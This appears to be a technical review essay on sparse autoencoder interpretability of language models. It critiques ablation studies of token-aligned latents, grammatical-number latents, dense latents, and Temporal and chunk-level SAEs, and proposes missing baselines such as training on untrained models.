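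Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report some support for the part of this argument about attention. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the weights the next layer's attention heads use to read the residual stream. In early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, latents that recognise input tokens can score higher on this measure than other latents. In later layers, and in most layers of the Gemma-2 models, latents tied to particular tokens score lower. The scores are computed from weights alone, so they indicate what the next layer is set up to respond to, not how it responds to a given text.

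Still, a model can depend on token identity without using the direction an SAE has found for it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that a latent's activations can be a poor predictor of what happens when the latent is changed. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the latent ranked first for this task by activations and outputs barely changed that probability, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

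They picked that example after the fact, but the pattern held across four pairs of models and SAEs. Among ablations that had any effect, predictions from a linear probe had the right sign in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the model's gradients. The probe may have done poorly partly because it uses only the last position, so it predicts no change for a latent that fires elsewhere.

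Guo and colleagues also explain why observation alone can't, in principle, determine the effect of changing an activation. Let $F(h)$ be the model's output as a function of the activation $h$, and suppose that the activations on all observed texts differ from one another only within some subspace. Adding $\zeta \cdot (h - h_1)$ to $F$, where $h_1$ is one of the observed activations and $\zeta$ is perpendicular to the subspace, leaves the output unchanged on every observed text. But it changes the effect of moving the activation by a fixed vector $\Delta$ by $\zeta \cdot \Delta$. The problem is worst with few texts, and their evaluation groups had at most 11 prompts each. Even with millions of texts, though, the simplest way to find out what a latent does is to delete it.

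### How the deletion works

Cho and colleagues did this for single-token latents. They selected latents by decoder alignment, which requires a latent's direction to be much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's. They then ran each model on 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens. Wherever latent $i$ fired with strength $f_i$, they replaced the residual vector $a$ with

$$a' = a - f_i\, w_i$$

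where $w_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, and let the rest of the model run as usual. The outcome is the change in the logit of the latent's own token $t_i$. A logit $z(t)$ is the score that the model gives to $t$ as the next token before it converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\Delta\text{logit}_i = z_{\text{ablated}}(t_i) - z_{\text{intact}}(t_i)$$

They averaged this over all positions where the latent fired, and left out latents that fired at fewer than five.

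For comparison, they deleted randomly chosen latents from the same SAE that were not single-token latents and whose typical activation was within a factor of two. They measured the same token's logit at the same positions. For each layer, they then tested whether the logit fell more for the token latents than for the controls, and corrected for running 208 such tests. The fall was significant in 178 of the 208:

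| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant fall | Median change in logit | Latents whose token keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
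| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

Gemma-3-1B accounts for 24 of the 30 layers without a significant fall.

Most of the effects are tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers a token's odds by about 0.24%. The fall is significant because it is consistent and because the controls had even smaller effects, with medians between 0 and −0.0012. Averages are larger than medians because a minority of latents have strong effects. Deleting a latent for a number or digit lowered the token's logit by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.22 for function words and 0.06 for content nouns. About half of the latents are for content nouns, and only 13% of those changed the logit by more than 0.1.

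### Early and late layers

In Gemma-2-2B, the effect of ablation grows with depth. With the GemmaScope SAEs, the token's logit falls by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter, which reduces the token's odds by 2% and 23%. With the BatchTopK SAEs, the average falls are 0.006 and 0.182.

Cho and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they measured disruption in later layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an activation from the middle of the network to show which tokens the model would predict at that point. In the two smaller Gemma models, deletions in early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total downstream disruption as deletions in late layers. They conclude that early token latents feed into the layers that follow and late ones affect the output directly.

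Much of the downstream contrast may arise because early latents have more layers after them. In a model with 26 layers, a latent in the first quarter has about 22 later layers on average, and a latent in the last quarter has about three. If the total sums the disruption across all later layers, this difference alone would produce a ratio of seven or eight, and three of the four reported ratios are no larger than that.

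The effect on the output doesn't always grow with depth either. In Gemma-2-9B, the average fall is about 0.2 in the first two layers, shrinks to 0.006 by layer 8 and reaches 0.62 at layer 39. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average fall is by far the largest at layer 1, at 1.83, and shrinks to 0.11 by layer 30.

### Differences between SAE families

Another of Cho and colleagues' main claims, based on the last column of the table, is that a latent's causal role depends on its SAE family. They applied the logit lens at the layer where they deleted the latent and checked whether the token's rank stayed within twice its previous value. For example, a token that ranked 40th had to stay in the top 80. They call this recovery and interpret a high recovery rate as redundancy, meaning other latents make up for the missing one. On this reading, LlamaScope latents are largely redundant, and most GemmaScope and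 BatchTopK latents are less so.

"Recovery" is a misleading name, because no later layer has run at that point, so nothing could have recovered. The Llama results also conflict with redundancy. Almost all tokens keep their rank at the layer of the deletion, but their final logits fall by a median of 0.37, more than 70 times as much as with either SAE family in Gemma-2-2B.

Liu and Deng's results suggest an explanation. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so a latent aligned with a token's embedding is also aligned with that token's output. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, and hardly any latents in its early layers point to particular output tokens. The logit lens uses the output matrix, so removing an early Llama latent would barely change the logit lens's predictions, even if later layers depended heavily on that latent.

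The abstract presents the contrast between SAE families as a comparison on the same base model. But LlamaScope is used only with Llama-based models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the SAE family from that of the model. The authors give more weight to comparisons within a single model, where GemmaScope and BatchTopK differ. In Gemma-3-1B, twice as many layers show a significant fall with BatchTopK as with GemmaScope. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, deleting the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowers the logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

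Sparsity alone can produce such differences. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, deleting a token latent lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 in a TopK SAE with 25 active latents and by 0.036 in one with 100. With four times as many latents sharing the reconstruction, deleting one had about a quarter of the effect. The language model is the same for both SAEs, so the size of the drop partly reflects how the SAE divides a token's vector among its latents. JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own threshold instead of fixing the number of active latents, showed no such trend.

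### What a lower logit means

The choice of logit is a more basic problem. The latent for " recipe" usually fires when the current token is " recipe", and Cho and colleagues measured the logit for " recipe" as the next token. Words rarely follow themselves, so lowering this logit doesn't make the model's prediction worse and may improve it. If the model has learned to use the current token, the evidence should appear in other logits, such as the one for " for".

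The logit can also fall without any later layer using the latent. The residual stream carries the latent's contribution to the output, where the model divides the vector by a scale factor $s$ and multiplies it by an output vector $U_t$ for each token. If the later layers don't react to the deletion and $s$ stays the same, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit}_i = -\frac{f_i\,(w_i \cdot U_{t_i})}{s}$$

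Deleting a latent therefore lowers its own token's logit if the latent's direction points towards that token's output vector. For example, with $f_i = 10$, $w_i \cdot U_{t_i} = 0.5$ and $s = 20$, the logit changes by −0.25, close to the late-layer average in Gemma-2-2B.

Cho and colleagues report that 89% of single-token latents promote their own token more than any other, compared with 12% of other latents. In Gemma-2, selecting latents for their alignment with a token's embedding almost guarantees that the direct effect is negative. The same would be true in an untrained network that uses one matrix for input and output, even though that network has learned nothing. A significant fall therefore shows that the latent's contribution reaches the output, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to use it.

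To check whether alignment explained the result, Cho and colleagues looked for control latents whose directions were equally close to the token's embedding, but found few. In GemmaScope, a typical token latent had at most two others within 0.02 of its cosine similarity, and in the Llama layers they examined it had none. They therefore used the five latents with the closest similarity, which were still less aligned by a median of 0.18 in GemmaScope and 0.51 in LlamaScope. The token latents had a significantly larger effect than these controls in eight of nine configurations, each a single layer of Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B.

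With gaps of that size, the comparison can't rule out a direct effect, because the formula predicts smaller direct effects for less aligned latents. The margin between token latents and controls also varied widely. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the average fall was 0.475 for token latents and 0.035 for controls. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, it was 1.91 for token latents and 1.32 for controls, so even poorly matched controls had more than two thirds of the token latents' effect.

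In Gemma-2-2B, 315 controls matched closely, and deleting them had practically no effect (a median of +0.00004, compared with −0.0032 for the token latents). However, the effects were measured where the token latent fires, and deleting a control that is inactive there changes nothing. The paper doesn't report how often the controls were active at those positions. If they had fired as strongly as the token latents, the formula would give a similar direct fall for both. The near-zero result therefore suggests that many controls were inactive, unless later layers cancelled the direct effect for the controls alone.

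Liu and Deng avoided this problem by pairing each latent with a control that fires at the same position. They chose latents whose directions point to a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of one word, and deleted each latent on the text that activates it most. This changed the logit of the latent's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. These effects are large and specific, but they again concern the logit that the latent's direction points to.

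*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a broader test that deleted latents one at a time from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and recorded the changes in all logits over 16 positions. The changes were about as concentrated as if 10–14% of the logits had shifted equally and the rest had stayed the same. For single coordinates of the residual stream, the figure was 60%. Deleting a latent can therefore affect thousands of logits, so the change in one token's logit is a poor summary. For a latent such as " recipe", the most informative test would be whether deleting it makes the model worse at predicting the words that usually follow.

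### Plural nouns and the verbs they govern

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give much stronger evidence about use because they measured the effect of latents on a later word. They studied how language models, mainly Pythia-70m, make a verb agree with its subject. They used pairs of sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". The outcome $B$ is the model's preference for a singular verb as the next word, calculated over 367 verb pairs such as "is" and "are".

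Instead of deleting a latent, they gave it the value that it has in the other sentence of the pair. For a plural sentence, the strength of the effect is

$$\text{strength} = \frac{B(\text{plural, with the latent's singular value}) - B(\text{plural})}{B(\text{singular}) - B(\text{plural})}$$

A strength of 0 means that the swap changes nothing, and 1 means that the model treats the plural sentence like the singular one.

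Solinsky and Pakhomov found that in Pythia-70m, more latents activate on plural nouns than affect the verb. A latent can therefore reliably encode that a noun is plural even though the model doesn't use it for agreement. The model may use it for something else, such as choosing between "it" and "they". An interpretability score would not show whether the model uses a latent for agreement.

The latents that do affect the verb support the view that token identity can be a real variable. Several come from an SAE trained on the embedding table, so their activation depends on the token alone. In sentences such as "The men that the dog sees", where a clause separates the subject from its verb, the strongest of these latents had a strength of 0.64 when swapped. The strongest embedding latents in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B had strengths of 0.56 and 0.46. In an untrained Pythia model, the embeddings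 are independent random vectors, so plural nouns share no direction. A latent for plural nouns is therefore something the model learned and uses, even though a list of words can predict when it fires.

For the same sentences, eight of Pythia-70m's embedding latents passed the test. Their strengths add up to 3.6, so their effects must overlap, and the strengths are not separate shares of one total. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some variables into several nearly identical latents.

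Switching a latent on artificially can also change the verb, even if the model doesn't normally use that latent to choose verbs. One latent in a late feed-forward layer strongly promoted plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov activated it at the end of a sentence. But in unaltered sentences it followed the number of the nearer noun, such as "dog" in "The men that the dog sees", so it can't be what makes the next verb agree with "men".

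Their work on attention shows why ablations need a random comparison. They examined a head that carries grammatical number from the subject to the end of the sentence, and deleted the 1,024 latents of its SAE one at a time from the vector that determines where the head attends. About 11.0% of these deletions weakened the connection by more than half, but so did 11.6% of deletions of random directions. Without that comparison, over 100 latents could have seemed important.

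## Latents that depend on context

In RES-JB, the public GPT-2 dictionary, 24% of the layer-8 latents do not fire on any single token placed after the opening marker. These are the obvious candidates for latents that depend on context, but a latent that requires two particular tokens in a row would not fire either. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore also tried 212,000 of the most common n-grams, up to six tokens long, and some latents still did not fire. They call these latents a minority, without giving a number, and say that they show more interesting semantic behaviour than the rest.

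A latent that fires on none of the 212,000 n-grams may still not depend on context. Even if all the n-grams were pairs, they would cover less than 0.01% of the 2.5 billion possible pairs. A latent for a little-known politician's full name might not fire on any of them, and a dead latent certainly wouldn't. The 24% also leaves out latents that fire on some bare token but still depend on context, as the apostrophe latents may. The true share of context-dependent latents could therefore be higher or lower than 24%.

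### How much text a latent needs

Dooms and Wilhelm measure how much preceding text a latent depends on by testing longer and longer endings of the prompt that activates it most. They record the shortest ending that makes the latent fire at all and the shortest that brings it to 90% of its maximum. They include only latents whose maximum exceeds 10, because a weak activation often means that the input barely matches the latent's encoder direction.

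Suppose a latent has an activation of 20 at the end of a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge. Its activation might be 3 on " Bridge" alone, 12 on " Gate Bridge" and 19 on " Golden Gate Bridge". It would then need one token to start firing and three to exceed 90% of its activation on the full sentence.

The test works well for comparing ordinary SAEs with tokenized ones, or early layers with late ones. It is less suited to estimating how many latents depend on context, because it uses one prompt per latent and measures only length. If the strongest example for a cooking latent ends in " casserole", that token alone may be enough to activate it, and the latent gets a length of one even if it fires throughout recipes. A latent for the last fragment of a long word may need four tokens, although it depends on a single word.

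### What the remaining latents respond to

Dooms and Wilhelm also gave tentative labels to the first 25 latents of their layer-8 tokenized TopK SAE. Four had only weak activations and two defied labelling. The other 19 divide as follows:

| Kind of trigger | Latents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a word | 4 | A single letter in a Polish word |
| Pair of tokens | 5 | A number followed by "feet" or "meters" |
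| Short phrase on one theme | 2 | Defence-related phrases |
| Short phrase near punctuation | 3 | "If" after a punctuation mark |
| Skipgram | 2 | Any word after "in the" |
| Local sequence | 1 | A run of punctuation or short first names |
| Repetition | 1 | A token that occurred earlier in the prompt |
| Theme of the passage | 1 | Film storylines |

At least 16 of the 19 latents seem to need only nearby tokens. In this small sample, handling the single token's contribution separately left mostly latents for word fragments and short phrases, and few for broader meaning.

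A skipgram is a token sequence with a gap that any token can fill. One of the two skipgram latents fires on whatever word follows "in the", and the other fires on "and" when "to" appears two tokens earlier. The first would probably have high token distribution entropy, since thousands of words can follow "in the". It would resemble a latent for a broad theme by that measure, even though it depends only on the two preceding tokens.

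The repetition latent is harder to reduce to text statistics. Any token can trigger it if the same token occurred earlier, so no list of n-grams describes it. The network has to compare the current token with previous ones, which a trained attention head can do. A random head has no general tendency to attend more to matching tokens. An untrained network is therefore unlikely to have such a latent, although Dooms and Wilhelm did not check this.

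They also picked out some latents from the rest of the dictionary, including one that fires on the full names of famous people, particularly politicians, and one that fires on commas inside parentheses. These two examples show that how far back a latent's trigger reaches is a poor guide to how much the model had to learn. The name latent may need only two or three tokens, but it depends on who is famous, which a model can only learn from data. For the comma latent, which has little meaning, the model has to register that a parenthesis is still open, perhaps many words after it began.

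### Dense latents

Some latents fire too often for any single token to account for them. Sun and colleagues, who mainly studied Gemma-2-2B, call a latent dense if it is active at more than 10% of positions, and no token is that common in ordinary English text.

When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents and retrained the autoencoder, almost no dense latents formed. Dense latents did form again when they instead removed the subspace of an equally large set of other latents. The result held at layer 25 for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

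Most of the very frequent ones also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so representing a quantity that can take either sign requires two latents. Sun and colleagues measure this with the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(w_i, w_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $w_i$ its decoder direction. The score is close to 1 if some other latent points the opposite way in both. Most latents that fire at more than 30% of positions score above 0.9, so each pair amounts to one signed axis in the residual stream.

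An axis can be present in the activations without being learned. Untrained networks might have dense axes too, for example because of position vectors, and Sun and colleagues did not test one. What the latents do is better evidence of learning. They describe six classes:

- **Position.** These latents follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole context. The paragraph latents ignored line breaks that the researchers inserted artificially, so they don't simply count from the last newline token.
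- **Meaningful words.** Many dense latents in early layers fire mostly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Whether a word belongs to this group predicts their firing with an AUROC of about 0.8.
- **Alphabet.** In the last layer, some latents raise or lower the scores of many possible next tokens that share a first letter.
- **Nullspace.** These latents lie partly in directions that the model's output matrix almost ignores.
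- **Context-binding.** In middle layers, some pairs seem to mark which of a text's current topics is active.
- **Principal component.** One pair reconstructs most of the direction in which activations vary most, with no obvious meaning.

The meaningful-word latents show that a dense latent can still depend largely on the current token, since a word's part of speech is often clear without context. There is stronger evidence that the nullspace latents are learned. Deleting one of them changed the entropy of the model's predictions (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens) far more than deleting random latents did. This effect shrank substantially when Sun and colleagues held the model's normalisation factor fixed. The model therefore seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence by changing the scale of the whole residual vector.

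Dense latents also show why counting latents can mislead. Sun and colleagues report that 21 of the dense latents at layer 25, or 20%, are alphabet latents. That implies about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of a dictionary of 16,384. Each fires at more than 10% of positions, so more than ten are active at an average position. A random sample of latents would contain very few dense ones, although they contribute to nearly every reconstruction.

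The context-binding pairs are the most unusual. In one text, a latent at layer 12 fires on facts about a casino, while the other latent in the pair fires on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents fire on healthcare and on a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what the model writes by pushing its activations towards one latent or the other while it continued texts. A language model then judged which latent's passages each continuation resembled more. For two of the pairs they describe, when the verdict changed, it changed in the direction of the push 76.5% and 81.5% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from a push with no relevant effect. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge rated 2–5% of cases unclear when the comparison passages came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts.

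This suggests that the latents' meaning changes from text to text. Sun and colleagues can't rule out a fixed meaning that is too abstract to describe, and they say they have explained fewer than half of all dense latents. The pairs were also selected for good results, so typical results are probably weaker. If the binding interpretation is right, automated scoring would undervalue such latents, because it relies on a single description fitting every text.

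### Rewarding agreement between adjacent tokens

Dense latents arise in ordinary SAEs, but Bhalla and colleagues change the training objective to get more latents that track meaning. They give 58 examples, from one public dictionary, of latents that activate on "the", and attribute such results more to the training method than to the language model.

Their Temporal SAE divides the dictionary into high-level latents, the first 20%, and low-level ones. For a batch of $N$ tokens, each with its predecessor, the loss is

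$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|x_i - \hat{x}_i^{\text{high}}\|_2^2 + \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2\Big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{contr}}$$

The high-level latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and then all the latents have to do so together. The new part is the contrastive term. Let $z_i$ be the high-level activations at token $i$, $z_i'$ those at the token before it, and $s$ the cosine similarity. Then

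$$L_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,\,z_i')}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_i,\,z_j')}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{s(z_j,\,z_j')}}{\sum_i e^{s(z_i,\,z_j')}}$$

The first sum is small if each token resembles its own predecessor more than the other predecessors in the batch, which mostly come from other texts. The second is small if each predecessor resembles the token that follows it more than the other tokens in the batch. A high-level latent for " recipe" fires at one token and not the next, which makes the two less similar, while a latent for cooking fires at both and makes them more similar. A latent that fires in every text doesn't help, because it also increases the similarity to the other predecessors. The term therefore rewards anything that stays constant within a text and differs between texts, including topic, language and format.

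Bhalla and colleagues compared this SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and with a Matryoshka SAE, which has the same two reconstruction terms but no contrastive term. All had about 16,000 latents with 20 active at a time. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| | Temporal | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
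| Change between tokens, all latents | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Change between tokens, high-level latents | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |
| Change between tokens, low-level latents | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |

The Temporal dictionary's reconstruction is only slightly worse, with an explained variance of 0.94 in Pythia-160M, compared with 0.95 for both alternatives. But as a whole, the dictionary is no steadier from token to token than the BatchTopK one. The new objective seems mainly to sort steady latents into one group and changeable ones into the other. The automated score doesn't reflect this difference.

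Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a few latents at a time, using exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The Temporal SAE did better than the other two SAEs at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as well at identifying parts of speech. Its success at matching tokens to questions is unsurprising, because the contrastive term trains for something close to that.

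Stronger pressure on latents to stay steady reduces the token-level detail they capture. In Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one, up to 25 positions back. Accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 percentage points, but accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10. When they made half of the latents high-level instead, question accuracy rose by 9 points and part-of-speech accuracy fell by 8.

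### Encoding whole passages

A Temporal SAE still has to reconstruct every token's activation. *Beyond Token Scale* instead encodes the average activation over a chunk, a continuous passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the averages for two neighbouring chunks of the same document, and let $\hat{y}(\mu)$ be the SAE's output for input $\mu$. The language model processes the chunks separately, so neither average contains information from the other chunk. *Beyond Token Scale* trains three versions of this SAE.

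Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives:

$$L_{\text{mean}} = \|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|_2^2$$

Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbour's average:

$$L_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|_2^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|_2^2\Big)$$

Joint-Chunk does both:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left[\frac{\|\hat{y}_{\text{self}}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|_2^2}{b_{\text{self}}} + \alpha\,\frac{\|\hat{y}_{\text{partner}}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|_2^2}{b_{\text{partner}}}\right]$$

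The constants $b$ are the errors that a fixed guess would make on each task. Only half of the latents help predict the neighbour. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.25. Training averages each loss over many chunks and adds a small term that reactivates inactive latents.

The experiments use layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, with 65,536 latents, 128 of them active on average, and one billion tokens of text. They include two token-level SAEs for comparison:

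| Test | Best chunk-level SAE reported | BatchTopK | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that count as semantic | 34.8% (Mean) | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| Neighbouring passage among the top five search results | 77.0% (Cross) | Below 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Backtracking recognised without cue words | 66% (Mean) | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Nearest documents from the same scientific field | 70.6% (Cross) | 66.7% | 67.8% |

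Averaging doubles the share of semantic latents, though about two thirds of the latents in the Mean-Chunk dictionary still fail the test. The Temporal SAE shows no improvement over BatchTopK, but this comparison could easily miss a real improvement. If the semantic share doubled among the Temporal SAE's high-level latents and stayed the same elsewhere, the total would rise only from about 17% to 21%. With 1,000 latents sampled from each dictionary, that increase is about twice the standard error of the difference.

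The search test is to find a passage's neighbour among 749 candidates, when the passage and its neighbour share at most 10% of their words. Cross-Chunk has an advantage on this test because it is trained to predict neighbours.

In the last row, BatchTopK's 66.7% is practically the same as Mean-Chunk's 66.6%, so an ordinary SAE's activations, when averaged over a document, group papers by field as well as Mean-Chunk's do. Much of the information about subject matter was already in the ordinary SAE's activations, spread over latents that don't individually have a semantic label.

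The backtracking result is the most direct evidence on the difference between words and meaning, since none of the reasoning candidates that Ma and colleagues examined survived paraphrasing. For each of five kinds of reasoning, the researchers chose one latent per SAE and set its threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of ordinary documents. A language model then wrote two new versions of each test passage, one that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words and one that kept cue words but removed the reasoning.

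This test is harder for the token-level SAEs by design. The rewriting targeted words that activated the BatchTopK and Temporal latents, removing them from the first version and keeping them in the second. *Beyond Token Scale* acknowledges this and argues that a useful detector should find reasoning even when the usual words are missing.

A combined score averages the share of cue-free passages that a latent detects and the share of cue-only passages that it rejects. BatchTopK scores 46.6%, Temporal 25.9%, and Joint-Chunk between 59.2% and 64.0% with three other values of $\alpha$. A latent that never fired would score 50%, so Joint-Chunk beats a useless detector by 9 to 14 points. Still, the Joint-Chunk latents must respond to more than the topic. Both rewritten versions keep the original topic, so a latent that responded only to the topic would tend to fire on both or neither and score about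 50%.

Chunk-level SAEs lose detail in exchange for these gains. Mean-Chunk explains 93.8% of the variance in the averages, but averaging has already removed most of the differences between tokens, so this figure isn't comparable with a token-level SAE's. Predicting a neighbour is much less exact. Joint-Chunk explained 67.0% of the variance, close to the 67.7% explained by an ordinary dense network trained for the task. None of the three versions reconstructs individual activations, so researchers can't put the output back into the model to calculate loss recovered. As with a turn-averaged SAE, they also can't tell which words activated a latent.

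### Topic or computation

A latent that stays active throughout a passage may reflect something the model has worked out, or merely which words the passage contains. The second is possible even without training. Just after the embedding lookup, leaving out any position vectors, the average over a chunk of $L$ tokens is

$$\mu = \sum_w \frac{n_w}{L}\, e_w$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times token $w$ occurs and $e_w$ is its embedding. This is a weighted list of the words in the passage. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model from 2003 that Bhalla and colleagues cite, finds topics from word counts alone. A chunk-level SAE could do something similar with random embeddings by forming a latent whose direction combines " flour", " oven" and " butter", because these words often occur together.

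Temporal SAEs have the same problem to a lesser degree. Random attention may add a small average of earlier tokens at each position. This average barely changes from one token to the next, so the contrastive term encourages the SAE to represent it.

Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts and noticed that some latents kept firing after the subject changed. They suggest the model retains earlier context. These latents don't depend on the current token alone, but an average of earlier tokens would also carry over from one text to the next.

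With Cross-Chunk, the SAE may learn some associations itself rather than get them from the language model. Its training data include about 2.5 million pairs of neighbouring passages. From these it could learn that passages about lava tend to be next to passages about eruptions, even if the language model's vectors for the two words were unrelated. Limiting the shared words in the search test doesn't rule this out, because the SAE may have learned the association from other documents.

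Neither paper reports a baseline with random weights. Some of Bhalla and colleagues' charts include a "Temporal (Random)" SAE, but "Random" refers to the randomly chosen earlier token. Heap and colleagues found that token distribution entropy rises with depth only in trained models, which suggests that training adds context-dependent latents. However, they used ordinary TopK SAEs, whose objective doesn't reward steadiness, so their result may not hold for these newer methods.

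The missing experiment is to train Temporal and chunk-level SAEs on an untrained copy of the same model and repeat the tests. Latents for broad topics might well reappear, and Cross-Chunk might still find some neighbouring passages. Recognising a change of plan in unfamiliar wording should be much harder, because the two rewritten versions share a topic and the cue words are misleading. A test that needs less compute is to shuffle the words within each passage. The word counts would stay the same, so a latent that responds only to topic should keep firing, while one that detects an open parenthesis or a revised plan should stop. But a latent could also stop firing because shuffled text is so unlike the model's training data.
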